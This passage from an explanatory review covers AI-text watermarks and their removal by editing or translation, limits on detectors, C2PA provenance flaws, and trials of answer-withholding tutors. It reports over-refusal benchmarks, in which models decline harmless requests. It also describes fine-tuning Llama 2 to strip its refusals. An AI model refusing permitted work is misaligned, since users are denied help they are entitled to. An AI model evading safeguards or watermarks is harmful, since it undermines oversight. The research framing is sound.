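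The green list slightly changes what the model writes, and a user who collected enough output could detect the change. *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (Christ, Gunn and Zamir, 2023) constructs a weak watermark that no efficient test can find without the key, however many prompts the user tries. The user therefore can't notice any loss of quality, which removes one reason for a company to refuse to add a watermark. Text written independently of the key has a negligible chance of triggering the detector. The proof assumes, as much of cryptography does, that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. As with the green list, the model must have made enough random choices. The paper also proves, under further assumptions, that no undetectable watermark is completely unremovable.

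Their scheme was fragile, but later ones tolerate some editing. Christ and Gunn (2024), in *Pseudorandom Error-Correcting Codes*, adapted error-correcting codes, which let a receiver recover a damaged message, so that the coded message looks random to anyone without the key. This gave the first undetectable watermark that survives a fixed rate of random substitutions and deletions. Golowich and Moitra (2024) extended the guarantee to a fixed share of insertions, substitutions and deletions, even when an adversary chooses them. *Ideal Pseudorandom Codes* (2024) argues that any watermark that is both undetectable and robust requires codes of this kind, in a formal sense. These guarantees hold only up to a certain amount of editing, so they don't contradict Zhang and colleagues, whose attacker can keep editing past that limit.

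In *The Coding Limits of Robust Watermarking for Generative Models*, Francati, Pawar and colleagues (2025) prove that a watermark built on a hidden string of bits can't survive if an attacker can change more than half of them. Replacing every bit with the result of a coin toss changes about half of them and leaves only noise. A detector that flagged noise would also flag unmarked work. The paper also constructs codes that tolerate changes to any fraction of the bits below one half, at least when the changes to different bits are independent. The bits are a layer beneath the words, so this doesn't mean that a student has to rewrite half an essay to remove a watermark.

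Ordinary editing is harder to analyse because inserting or deleting a word shifts everything after it. *High-Rate Public-Key Pseudorandom Codes for Edit Errors* (2026) calls the theory for such edits "far from satisfactory" and offers new codes. Wang and Shang (2025), in *Watermarks for Language Models via Probabilistic Automata*, give one scheme that is practical and another that is provably undetectable, so a gap remains between what is practical to run and what can be guaranteed. *Can we Watermark Low-Entropy LLM Outputs?* (2026) gives a scheme for text where the model has little choice of words. The scheme stays undetectable and almost never flags unmarked text, whichever model it is applied to.

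*Distortion-Free Semantic Watermarks for Black-Box Generative Models* (2026) puts the watermark in a text's meaning rather than its exact words. Its guarantees cover edits that roughly preserve the meaning, which should include much ordinary rewording. They are stronger when the model's possible answers differ more in meaning, so the scheme should suit an open essay question better than a summary of a set article. The watermark still isn't strong in Zhang and colleagues' sense, because their attacker may change what the essay argues as long as the grade stays the same.

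### Detection without a watermark

Detectors that don't rely on a watermark usually give each text a score and flag those above some threshold. Sadasivan, Kumar and colleagues (2023), in *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?*, prove a limit on all such detectors, including ones that nobody has invented yet:

AUROC ≤ 1/2 + TV − TV²/2

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the chance that a detector gives a randomly chosen AI text a higher score than a randomly chosen human text. A detector that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5 and a perfect one has 1. TV, the total variation distance between AI and human writing, is the largest difference, over all sets of texts, between the probability that an AI text is in the set and the probability that a human text is. For example, if 60% of AI essays and 40% of human essays have some combination of features, TV is at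 least 0.2. It is 0 if AI and human texts have the same distribution and 1 if no text could come from both sources.

If TV is 0.2, the bound is 0.5 + 0.2 − 0.02 = 0.68, so no detector can rank the AI essay above the human one more than 68% of the time. TV also limits how many AI essays a detector can catch, because the share of AI essays it flags can exceed its false positive rate by at most TV. With a TV of 0.2 and a false positive rate of 1%, a detector catches at most 21% of AI essays. Catching 90% at the same false positive rate would require a TV of at least 0.89.

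Nobody knows the true TV for student essays. Sadasivan and colleagues assume that it shrinks as models improve, and they support this with artificial data and rough estimates for four sizes of GPT-2, a model from 2019. The assumption is plausible but not certain, because companies train chatbots to give answers that users like, not to write like a typical student, and a more capable model may have a more recognisable style. But users could ask such a model to imitate someone, so a large TV for its default style would do little to help a school catch determined cheats.

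The same bound applies to watermarks, but a watermark raises TV by giving AI text a property that human text almost never has. *Who Wrote This?* (Schnell, 2026) describes this as changing the experiment.

### When more text helps

Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection*, reply that the bound looks so discouraging because it applies to a single sample. As long as human and AI writing differ at all, a detector with enough samples from the same source can tell whether that source is human or AI. The number of samples needed grows roughly as 1/TV², so halving TV quadruples it.

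For example, a weak test that flags 60% of AI samples and 40% of human ones is right 60% of the time on a single sample. Taking the majority result from 25 independent samples from the same source raises its accuracy to about 85%, and using 101 samples raises it to about 98%. Both theorems can therefore be true, since one limits how accurate a detector can be with a given amount of text and the other shows how accuracy changes as the amount grows.

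Chakraborty and colleagues' main example is a social media account with many posts. A teacher with one essay has less evidence. A long essay is better evidence than a short one because it contains more sentences, but they share a subject and an author, so they aren't independent. Chakraborty and colleagues show that such dependence increases the number of samples needed for detection. *Hidden Human-Like Nature of Machine-Generated Texts* (2026) finds that this number also increases with the share of an AI text that reads like human writing. Having a year's essays helps if the student wrote all or none of them, but helps much less if the student used a chatbot for only one.

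Courts also vary in how many samples they have. A court deciding whether one company produced thousands of fake product reviews by machine may have enough, but a court with a single disputed letter doesn't, and it can't ask for more examples of the same letter.

More samples also don't tell a teacher how a particular student writes. Garland (2026), in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations*, notes that the earlier theorems compare AI with a single, known kind of human writing, whereas a university has thousands of students with different styles. Suppose that 10% of students write so much like the AI that TV is at most 0.05 for each of them. A detector that catches 80% of AI essays must then wrongly flag at least 75% of those students' own essays, or at least 7.5% of all honest essays at the university. If the university caps the false positive rate at 1% for every student, and the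 student whose writing is closest to the AI's has a TV of 0.05, the detector can catch at most 6% of AI essays.

Garland chose these numbers as illustrations, and nobody has measured the real ones. The mathematics is elementary, as Garland says, but it shows that the average error rate can be low even when the rate for a few students is very high, and that a better detector can't remove this problem if it is given only one essay. The overlap is probably larger for tightly specified tasks, such as a 500-word summary, than for personal reflections. Garland recommends that universities collect other evidence, including drafts, oral exams and earlier writing by the same student.

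Schnell explains in the same terms why an oral exam can do better than any detector. A detector analyzes a finished essay, but an examiner can choose each question based on the last answer, looking for places where a student who understands the essay would respond differently from one who doesn't. The exam doesn't establish who wrote the essay, but it tests whether the student can explain and extend the argument, which may matter more to a teacher. Nerves and fluency still affect the result, so oral exams also produce errors.

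### How many accusations would be wrong

A detector's false positive rate is the share of honest students it flags. A student facing an accusation needs to know what share of flagged students are honest, which also depends on how common AI-written essays are.

Suppose 10,000 students each hand in an essay, and AI wrote 1,000 of the essays. A detector catches 80% of AI essays and wrongly flags 1% of human ones, so it flags 800 AI essays and 90 human essays. If the school treats every flag as proof, it accuses 890 students, 90 of them wrongly. About 10% of the accusations are false, even though the false positive rate is only 1%.

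| Share of essays written by AI | Students accused | Wrongly accused | Share of accusations that are wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 179 | 99 | 55% |
| 10% | 890 | 90 | 10% |
| 50% | 4,050 | 50 | 1% |

The detector is the same in every row. If a school persuades most students to stop using AI, a larger share of its remaining accusations will be false. The percentage a detector displays doesn't solve this problem. Schnell notes that "98% AI-generated" might mean a probability, the share of sentences that look like AI, or a rescaled score. Even if it is a probability, it may assume a mix of human and AI essays that differs from the one in the classroom.

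The risk of a false accusation also grows over a degree. With a false-flag rate of 1% per essay, an honest student who submits 40 essays would have a 33% chance of being flagged at least once, if the errors were independent. They probably aren't, since a student whose style resembles the AI's will keep being flagged. The false flags then fall on fewer students, but those students face repeated accusations, which a careless panel might take as confirming one another.

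A watermark with a threshold of 4 would do far better. At 3 false positives in 100,000, it would wrongly flag one of the 9,000 honest students in about a quarter of such batches. Even if the true rate were ten times higher, it would wrongly flag about three students rather than 90. This low false positive rate is the strongest argument for watermarks over other detectors, but it doesn't help the school catch students whose chatbot adds no watermark.

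### Signed records

Provenance records depend on cryptography rather than statistical differences. The main standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), an industry group whose members include Adobe, Google and Microsoft. When a camera or editing program creates a record, it first lists assertions about the file, such as which device took the picture and what edits followed. It also computes a hash of the content. *Signing Right Away* (2025) describes this hash as a fingerprint of the final pixels, so any later change to them will be detectable.

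The program then gathers the assertions into a claim and signs it with a private key, a secret number that only the signer should have. Anyone can check the signature with the matching public key, and a certificate links that key to a named signer. C2PA's *Content Credentials* specification calls this bundle a manifest. A separate time-stamp service can add evidence of when the claim was signed.

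C2PA's *Content Credentials* sets the order in which software checks a file. The software finds the current manifest and its claim, then tests the signature, the time-stamp and whether the issuer has withdrawn the certificate. It then checks the assertions, the records of any earlier files that went into this one, and finally whether the content still matches the manifest. C2PA (2025) also maintains lists of trusted signers and time-stamp services, because a valid signature from an unknown party gives little assurance.

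If every check passes, someone with the signer's key made those statements, and nobody has since altered them or the content they cover. The statements may still be false, and *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) stresses that a signature doesn't certify the truth of what it covers. According to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026), trust in the content depends on trust in the signer. If someone points a signing camera at a screen playing a deepfake, the record will correctly state that the camera took the picture, but a court would still need evidence about the scene.

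A missing provenance record doesn't prove that a file is fake or genuine. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) explains that signing is optional and that screenshots, re-encoding and most uploads strip the record out. Suppose a court initially thinks a video is as likely to be fake as genuine, and that 95% of genuine videos and 99% of fakes reach court without a record. The missing record then raises the probability of a fake from 50% to 51%. If only 10% of genuine videos lacked a record, the probability would rise to 91%, though an honest witness with an old phone could still have no record to show. The weight of a missing record therefore depends on how people and platforms handle files, which cryptography can't settle.

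A watermark can partly make up for lost provenance records. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026) notes that a watermark in the image may survive a screenshot that removes the manifest, and a reviewer can then use it to find a fuller record stored elsewhere.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, Krawetz and colleagues, 2026) finds that versions 2.2 to 2.4 of the standard's specification don't achieve even their limited security goals. Software can follow the rules without checking whether a certificate has been withdrawn, so a stolen key may keep producing records that look valid. An attacker can replace a time-stamp without being detected. The rules also let a device leave parts of a file unprotected, and the researchers changed the location stored in a picture from a Google phone without the checking software detecting the change. A signed image from Arizona's Secretary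 of State passed verification in January 2025 but failed a year later, although nobody had changed the file.

Golaszewski and colleagues conclude that courts shouldn't yet rely on C2PA records as evidence. But most of the faults they found are engineering faults, for which they propose repairs, and version 2.3 of C2PA adopted some of their suggestions. No theorem rules out a sound signature scheme the way Zhang and colleagues' theorem rules out a strong watermark. Even after the repairs, signers could still lie and files could still lose their records.

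### Users who make no effort to evade

The impossibility theorems describe the best an attacker could do. For a student who pastes in a chatbot's answer unchanged, the 98.4% detection rate that Kirchenbauer and colleagues measured is a better guide. But no theorem can show how many students would start rewording their essays once the school announced it was checking.

AI-written text can also lack a watermark without anyone having tried to remove it. A student may rewrite a chatbot's draft to understand it better, translate it, or use a chatbot that doesn't add watermarks. If the student rewrote the draft, it isn't clear that a check that finds no watermark has failed. Schnell points out that "AI-written" could refer to the ideas, the structure, the first draft or the final words, and a school has to decide which of these it forbids before anyone can count the check's errors.

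Modest differences in how students behave could decide whether watermarking or supervised exams are better. With the invented costs used earlier, a watermark and its checks are better only if they prevent more than 55% of the harm from ghostwritten essays. Suppose that catching an essay prevents its harm, and that the check catches 98% of unaltered, marked text but nothing else. If 80% of the students who cheat use a marked chatbot, and 80% of those hand in its text unaltered, the school catches 63% of the ghostwritten essays and the watermark is better. If both figures are 70%, the school catches 48% and the exams are better.

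## Experiments on fixes built into models

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic, which makes the chatbot Claude, tells its models to refuse all help with coursework. Their published rules leave most of the judgement to students, schools and the businesses that build products on the models. Most experiments have tested milder fixes than refusal, mainly tutors that hold back answers and watermarks that readers don't notice.

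### What developers' published rules ask

Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, as of November 2026, forbids users to "plagiarize or submit AI-assisted work without proper permission or attribution". An earlier version banned plagiarism and "other forms of academic dishonesty" outright. Under the newer wording, whether a student breaks the rule depends on what the school allows and what the student discloses. Claude usually can't determine either of these from a request for an essay, and Anthropic will rarely learn what the student handed in. Anthropic can warn or ban users, but in practice the school has to enforce the rule.

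The policy is stricter on deception and impersonation. Users may not impersonate real people to mislead others, or convince anyone that they are dealing with a human when they aren't, although clearly disclosed parody and fiction are allowed. A business that runs a public chatbot on Claude must tell people that the chatbot is an AI, at least at the start of each session or in the interface. Users may not bypass other websites' safeguards, which seems to cover CAPTCHAs.

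If a university uses Claude to recommend whether a student is guilty of misconduct, Anthropic requires the university to tell the student that AI was involved and to have a qualified person review the recommendation, with the power to change it. These requirements may protect some students more than their own university's procedures do, but only if the university knows about them.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026), which the company uses in training, mostly explains values instead of listing forbidden requests. Its honesty rules apply only to Claude's own sincere statements. Claude should not deny being an AI to someone who sincerely asks, but the rules don't cover an essay that a student will sign. Claude should also consider whether users would, on reflection, endorse how they rely on it. This is a reason to teach a student who says they want to learn, but it offers little guidance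 when a student just pastes in the question.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, which aims to make models useful, prevent serious harm and protect the company from legal and reputational damage (OpenAI, 2025). According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, some of the company's own rules can never be overridden, and below them a developer's instructions outrank a user's. So a company that builds a maths tutor on an OpenAI model can tell it to withhold answers, and the model should keep doing so when a pupil asks it to stop. Ordinary ChatGPT has no such instruction. OpenAI's summaries of its changes to the Spec between September 2025 and August 2026 cover topics including teenagers, mental health and AI agents, but do not mention coursework.

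Models also don't always follow these documents. In *Introducing Model Spec Evals*, Guo and Wolfe (2026) present tests of how closely OpenAI's models follow the Spec, which they call a "north star" that the company is still moving towards.

### A tutor that withholds answers

The best-known experiment on a built-in fix is the maths trial that Ansari cites, which took place at a large high school in Turkey in the autumn of 2023. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues gave nearly a thousand pupils one of two AI tutors or none, and reported the results in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in PNAS in 2025).

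About fifty classes in grades 9 to 11 each had four 90-minute sessions, which together covered about 15% of the term's maths curriculum. A teacher first reviewed a topic. The pupils then worked through practice problems, and finally they sat an exam without books or laptops, in which each problem closely resembled one they had practised. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades. Bastani and colleagues assigned whole classes to one of three conditions:

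- Pupils with no AI had their notes and textbook.
- Pupils with the plain chatbot also had GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time, in an interface like ChatGPT's. Its instructions told it to help with the current problem.
- Pupils with the tutor had the same model and interface, but its instructions told it to give hints and never the full solution. They also contained the correct solution and a list of common mistakes, both written by teachers.

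The main analysis covered 839 pupils. It left out pupils who hadn't completed a survey, as well as honours classes, because the school doesn't fill those at random. Graders who didn't teach the pupils marked their work.

| Condition | Practice score (out of 100) | Exam score without AI (out of 100) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 28 | 32 |
| Plain chatbot | 42 | 27 |
| Tutor that withholds answers | 65 | 32 |

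The plain chatbot raised practice scores by 48% and lowered exam scores by 17%. The tutor raised practice scores by 127% and left exam scores almost unchanged. The standard error of the exam loss implies a 95% confidence interval from about 3% to about 30%, so the plain chatbot probably did some harm, but how much is uncertain. As far as this exam could measure, pupils learned no more with the tutor than they would have with a textbook.

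Pupils seem to have copied the plain chatbot's answers, which may be why it did harm. Their most common message asked for the answer. The chatbot's errors in reasoning also lowered practice scores about as much as its errors in arithmetic, although pupils should have found the arithmetic errors easier to catch. The chatbot may also have misled pupils, since it gave the right answer to the practice problems only 51% of the time, but Bastani and colleagues found no evidence that its reasoning errors on a practice problem lowered scores on the matching exam problem. If copying was the cause, a more accurate chatbot would not remove the harm, and might add to it by making copying more rewarding.

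The trial can't show which part of the tutor's design protected pupils. The tutor's instructions included both a rule against giving answers and notes on solutions and likely mistakes, which teachers had spent hours preparing. A company could add the rule to a chatbot used by millions, but it couldn't write notes on every problem teachers set. Current models may need the notes less, because they can solve school maths problems themselves.

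### When students can switch

During the practice, the laptops opened directly on the assigned tool. Pupils couldn't use other websites or applications, and a teacher and a technician watched to make sure they didn't. These precautions were necessary to compare the tools fairly, but they also removed the easiest way around the fix, which is to open another chatbot, as a pupil doing homework on a phone can do in seconds.

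If half the pupils given the tutor had used the plain chatbot instead, and had lost as much as the pupils assigned to it, the tutor group's average exam loss would have been 2.9 points. The loss in the trial was 0.4 points for the tutor group and 5.4 for the plain chatbot group. The real loss might be larger than 2.9, because the pupils who switch are likely to be the ones who most want to copy.

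In 2023, pupils had less reason to switch from the tutor to the plain chatbot. The plain chatbot was wrong about half the time, so a pupil who cared only about the practice mark did better with the tutor. A current chatbot makes far fewer mistakes in school maths, so that pupil would get a high mark for almost no work. Pupils may also not notice that they learn less after switching. In the trial, those with the plain chatbot didn't think they had learned less, and those with the tutor thought they had done better in the exam when they hadn't.

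Other evidence comes from students who choose their own tools. PPC Land, a trade news site, reported in June 2026 on a working paper by Strömberg, Lei and Wu that followed 26,811 Chinese secondary pupils over 30 months. AI raised their homework scores by 18%, cut their time on assignments by about a third and lowered their scores in closed-book exams by 20%. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026), which uses logs from the maths platform ALEKS, also reports that AI reduced study time and how much students learned. Neither study randomly assigned AI to students, so both are weaker than the Turkish trial at isolating the cause, but they measure behaviour that the trial ruled out.

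An ordinary chatbot doesn't always harm learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, Contractor and Reyes (2026) gave 211 American undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic, such as gene editing, and write an essay on it. Half the rooms allowed any AI tool and half allowed none. On an unaided test straight afterwards, students without AI scored 56.3% and students with AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher. A week later, the difference was 3.9 points.

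These students mostly asked the chatbot to explain things. According to the logs, 61% of those who used AI worked with it throughout, 27% also had it do some of the work, and 9% just had it do the work. The essays of that last group were rated 1.5 standard deviations above those of students without AI, but the advantage was gone a week later, when everyone wrote unaided. The students chose how to use the chatbot, so those who delegated may have differed in other ways, and there were very few of them. Everyone also had the same amount of time and little else to do with it. Contractor and Reyes warn that students outside the laboratory may use AI to finish sooner, and they do not conclude from their result that wider use will raise learning overall.

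They also collected six experiments that steered learners towards using the same AI tool more actively. Four of these raised later test scores, by between 0.13 and 0.78 standard deviations. One of the four was the Turkish tutor, which raised scores by 0.18 standard deviations compared with the plain chatbot. But a scaffolded tutor in another experiment did no better than ChatGPT. Two of the successes, written guidance to students and a requirement to take notes, didn't require changing the model. A teacher can do both, though students can ignore them, just as they can stop using a tutor.

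### Trials of study modes

AI companies now offer something like the Turkish tutor as an option. OpenAI introduced study mode in 2025. Edutopia's *Putting ChatGPT's Study Mode Through Its Paces* (2026) reports that the company had already conceded that students could use standard ChatGPT as an "answer machine". Study mode asks questions and guides students step by step. OpenAI's *Introducing study mode* explains that the feature runs on extra instructions to the ordinary model, so its behaviour can be inconsistent. A student who gets impatient can turn it off.

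OpenAI's *New tools for understanding AI and learning outcomes* (2026) reports a randomised trial with more than 300 college students preparing for exams in neuroscience and microeconomics. Some studied with one of two versions of study mode in sessions of about 40 minutes. The rest used Google Search, YouTube and similar resources, with AI summaries switched off. Students offered study mode scored about 15% higher in microeconomics. In neuroscience the difference was too small to distinguish from chance, and technical problems had reduced some students' study time.

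The trial shows that study mode can be better than no AI, but because no group used standard ChatGPT, it doesn't show that study mode's restraint helps. Students might have gained as much from the ordinary chatbot, as they did in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, or done worse, as in Turkey. OpenAI says that short trials like this one miss effects on persistence and motivation, and is running a several-month study of nearly 20,000 Estonian students aged 16 to 18.

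Google's larger trial has a similar gap. *Teaching with Gemini* (2026), by Google's LearnLM Team and the organisation Fab AI, reports an experiment with 1,763 pupils in 48 maths classes in Sierra Leone. Half the classes used Guided Learning, the study mode of Google's chatbot Gemini, in about half their lessons for eight weeks. Their scores rose by 0.258 standard deviations (95% confidence interval 0.027 to 0.488) relative to classes with standard teaching, roughly enough to move a pupil from the middle of the group to the 60th percentile. Pupils who were already strong gained most.

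Only 5% of pupils' conversations with Gemini focused on seeking direct answers, and only 2.1% of Gemini's messages gave direct solutions. But the pupils worked in pairs on a task the teacher had prepared, with a class discussion afterwards, so it would have been hard to use Gemini just to finish early. The LearnLM Team write that what they tested "is not a technological fix" and that the teachers' contribution was as essential as Gemini's.

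*AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (LearnLM Team and Eedi, 2025) reports an earlier British trial, run with the maths platform Eedi, in which teachers or tutors were also present. Some of the 165 pupils, from five schools, chatted with human tutors and others with Google's model. Expert tutors checked every message the model drafted and approved 76.4% with at most a tiny edit. The pupils whose messages came from the model did at least as well as the others. Such trials give schools evidence for a package of software, lesson time and staff, but much less evidence about a study mode that a student uses alone, with the answer one click away.

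### SynthID-Text

Google has also tested a watermark on live users. SynthID-Text, developed by its laboratory Google DeepMind, differs from the green-list scheme because it doesn't raise the scores of favoured words. It holds a small tournament for each token:

1. The model draws several candidates from its usual probabilities, eight for a tournament of three rounds. A likely word may be drawn more than once.
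2. A hash function combines a secret key with the previous four tokens and gives each candidate a value of 0 or 1 for each round.
3. The candidates meet in pairs. The one with the higher value goes through, and a coin toss settles ties.
4. The winner of the last round becomes the next token in the text.

Both candidates in a pair are drawn from the same probabilities, and their values are effectively random, so neither has an advantage on average. Across many keys, each word wins as often as the model would have chosen it anyway. But with any particular key, the winners have more 1s than chance would produce, and software with the key can count those 1s.

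In the first round, for example, if the two candidates are different words, at least one has a 1 three times out of four, so the winner's value averages 0.75. If they are the same word, it averages 0.5. If half the pairs are the same word, the overall average is 0.625, and a 200-token passage will have about 125 first-round 1s, compared with about 100 in unmarked text. Each later round adds less evidence than the one before, because the surviving candidates are more often the same word. Like the green list, the tournament leaves little trace where only one word fits.

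Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024) gave watermarked text to a random share of Gemini's users in an experiment reported in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, published in Nature. Across nearly 20 million responses, the rates of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings did not differ significantly between marked and unmarked text. This was strong evidence that a company can watermark a popular chatbot's text without annoying its users, which had been one of the main practical objections. The experiment did not test whether a teacher could find the watermark in essays students handed in.

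The design suggests that light editing will weaken the watermark and heavy editing will remove most of it. Each value depends on a token and the four before it, so changing one word can change the values at five positions. If a student changes one word in ten at random, about 59% of positions keep their original values, and at three in ten, about 17% do. Translation replaces the tokens altogether. Google warns in its documentation that thorough rewriting or translation can greatly reduce the detector's confidence, and *Robustness Assessment and Enhancement of Text Watermarking for Google's SynthID* (2025) found large losses after paraphrasing and after translation into another language and back.

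### Refusals and the harmless requests they block

Refusals are more noticeable to honest users than watermarks. Researchers measure over-refusal, or how often a model declines harmless requests, with prompts that only sound dangerous. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 250 of them, including a question about how to kill a Python process, which means stopping a computer program. Llama 2, Meta's open-weight model from that year, refused more than a third, while GPT-4 refused far fewer. *OR-Bench* (2024) used 80,000 prompts and found that models that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of nearly 0.9.

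Developers have since replaced those models and changed how they train refusals. In September 2025, OpenAI switched the Model Spec to "safe completion", in which a model tries to give a helpful answer within safe limits where it might once have declined. The old rates are therefore a poor guide to current chatbots, and an even poorer guide to a ban on coursework, which neither benchmark tests. Better training can teach a model to recognise from its wording that a question about killing a Python process is harmless. But teachers and students may send the same request for an essay, so a model that refuses 90% of such requests from students who mean to cheat will also refuse about 90% of those from teachers.

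Users of an open-weight model can modify it to remove most of its refusals. In 2023, Lermen, Rogers-Smith and Ladish spent less than $200 to produce a version of the largest Llama 2 chat model that refused only about 1% of harmful requests on two benchmarks. People who used the model as Meta released it still had some harmless questions declined.

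## Experiments on recognising AI work

If staff or software could reliably identify AI work, a school or court could keep its old methods whatever AI companies did. In experiments, most people can't reliably identify it. The best software now catches nearly all text written entirely by a model and rarely flags human writing, but it does worse on text that a person and a model produced together.

### Judging by eye and ear

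American courts rely on judges and jurors to decide whether a recording is genuine. This assumes that they can tell, or at least know when they can't. Legal Theory Blog's *Wang, Cerrone & Sevier on the Authentication Illusion* (2026) reports an experiment that tested this assumption. Henry Wang, Gino Cerrone and Justin Sevier, of Florida State University, asked 1,783 adults, including judges, lawyers and law students, to classify 28 images, videos, audio clips and text passages as authentic or AI-generated. Overall, they did slightly but significantly worse than chance.

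| Medium | Accuracy | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Images | At chance | Accepting synthetic images as genuine |
| Audio | At chance | Accepting synthetic audio as genuine |
| Video | Below chance | Dismissing genuine video as fake |
| Text | Below chance | Dismissing genuine text as fake |

A jury could convict an innocent person because it believed a cloned voice, or acquit a guilty one because it dismissed a genuine video as fake (the "liar's dividend"). Legal training made no difference. Participants were most confident about the medium they judged least accurately. Taking the test lowered their confidence, but the size of the drop had little to do with how well they had done.

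It is odd for people to do worse than chance, because someone who couldn't tell genuine videos from synthetic ones would be right about half the time if there were equal numbers of each. The choice of videos could explain the result in two ways. Some videos may mislead people, such as a genuine one with strange lighting. If participants judged five of seven videos correctly half the time and the other two only a quarter of the time, their accuracy would be 43%. The numbers of genuine and synthetic videos could also be unequal, as they would have to be with seven videos. If four of the seven were genuine, and participants called 70% of all videos fake without being able to tell them apart, they would be right 47% of the time.

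Testing so many people gives a precise estimate of performance on these 28 items, but reveals much less about performance on other recordings. The result is good evidence that courts can't rely on untrained people to recognise fakes, but it doesn't show that courts would do better by reversing jurors' judgements. Matching each genuine item with fakes of the same scene would make the result depend less on which items the researchers picked. The Chaire L.R. Wilson's *Scribo, Ergo Sum* describes a test of synthetic legal evidence built this way, with 200 genuine images and six AI versions of each, but only 17 participants.

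In other experiments, most people also couldn't tell AI work from human work. *As Good as a Coin Toss* (Cooke, Edwards and colleagues, 2024) tested people on images, video and audio, and they did about as well as chance. In *Can Humans Tell?* (Loth, Kappes and Pahl, 2026), 1,054 people made 2,318 judgements of news articles and couldn't reliably distinguish the work of six language models from that of human writers.

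Experience with language models seems to help people recognise AI text. Russell, Karpinska and Iyyer (2025), in *People who frequently use ChatGPT for writing tasks*, hired people to judge whether AI had written each of 300 articles, some of which the researchers had disguised by paraphrasing. People who rarely or never used language models did badly and were overconfident, but five who often used them for writing and editing did very well. Schools might therefore hope to train their markers to recognise AI work.

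### AI answers in real exams

*A real-world test of artificial intelligence infiltration of a university examinations system* (Scarfe, Watcham and colleagues, 2024) reports the best-known test of whether markers can recognise AI work, run at the University of Reading, in England, in summer 2023. The researchers set up accounts for 33 fictitious students and submitted GPT-4's answers to take-home exams in five psychology modules. The markers received these 63 AI submissions among 1,134 real ones. They didn't know about the test, saw no names and had no AI detector in their marking software. The researchers deleted reference lists and formatted the essays but otherwise left the answers as GPT-4 wrote them, which should have made them easier to spot than answers a cheating student had carefully edited.

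Markers flagged four of the 63 AI submissions, leaving 94% unflagged, and the markers mentioned AI in only two of the four cases. All four were sets of short answers, and markers flagged none of the 17 essays. On average, the AI submissions scored a little over five percentage points higher than the students', or just over half a degree class. Only 16% of the students' submissions beat the median AI grade on the same module. AI did worse than most students on the one final-year module, but that result is based on three submissions.

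The test measured what markers reported, which may be less than they suspected. *Education and Training Assessment and Artificial Intelligence* suggests that academics may hesitate to flag work when they can't verify that AI produced it. Some of the Reading markers had run suspicious answers through online detectors or put the exam questions to ChatGPT for comparison. But a marker who suspects cheating and does nothing protects the value of the grade no more than one who notices nothing. The test also can't show how often markers wrongly suspect honest students, because some of the real students may have used AI too.

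GPT-4 is now far behind the best models, so the Reading grades don't show how well current AI would do. Later work suggests that grades still don't distinguish AI work from students' work. In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), human markers gave physics essays by students an average of 66.2 and essays by AI 66.4. AI models that marked the same essays gave the AI-written ones lower scores. *Generative AI performance in core undergraduate mathematics* (2025) describes a test closer to Reading's design, in which researchers copied ChatGPT's answers by hand into 40 exam scripts and slipped them into normal marking. The test was meant to measure ChatGPT's performance, not whether markers noticed.

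In a study by The Open University and NCFE, a British awarding body, 43 markers graded almost a thousand scripts and flagged those they thought AI had written, according to FE Week's *AI can pass almost all level 3 assessments, study finds*. NCFE's *Our Assessment Innovation Fund pilot with The Open University* reports that a short training course helped markers catch more AI answers at most levels, but also led them to flag more genuine ones. The supposed hallmarks of AI, such as superficial answers that miss the point of the question, are also common in weaker students' work. A school that taught its markers to look for these signs would probably make most of its false accusations against students who were already struggling.

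Setting more realistic tasks may not help markers either. Many universities favour "authentic" assessments, which imitate professional work, partly because they hope AI will do them badly. *The Impact Of Generative AI On Academic Integrity Of Authentic Assessments* (2025) found that AI could do such work well enough to get past experienced academics, and that markers could both miss AI work and wrongly suspect students' own work.

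### Software on unedited text

Early detectors were poor. OpenAI withdrew one of its own, which caught only 26% of AI text, according to Scarfe and colleagues. By 2025 the best were much better. *Artificial Writing and Automated Detection* (Jabarian and Imas, 2025) tested three commercial detectors and an older open one on 1,992 passages, ranging from news to restaurant reviews. Pangram, one of the commercial detectors, made almost no errors on medium and long passages. It was the only detector of the four that could keep false positives to 0.5% or less without missing much AI text.

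General-purpose models have since become about as accurate as Pangram. Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier models need only one text*, gave models a single document and asked whether a person or an AI had supplied its ideas and its prose. The documents came from 24 public datasets that include student essays, peer reviews, fiction and news. One of the researchers works for Pangram's maker, but the results don't favour the company, since they show that customers can get similar accuracy elsewhere.

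| Result | Pangram 4.1 | Google's Gemini 4 Carbon | Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human English text wrongly flagged for its prose | 0.00% | 0.01% | 0.10% |
| Fully AI-written text caught | 96.7% | 97.3% | 98.6% |
| AI prose caught when the ideas were human | Not scored | 81.3% | 82.4% |
| AI ideas caught when the prose was human | Not tested | 62% | 64% |

Sadasivan and colleagues' theorem implies that a detector can catch 97% of the AI texts in these documents with almost no false positives only if TV, the distance between human and AI writing, is about 0.97 or more. They assumed that this distance would shrink as models improved, but for undisguised text it evidently hasn't shrunk enough to hinder the best detectors. The models' success doesn't seem to come from having seen the benchmarks in training, because accuracy fell by at most 3.4% on 200 stories that appeared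 after their training data ended.

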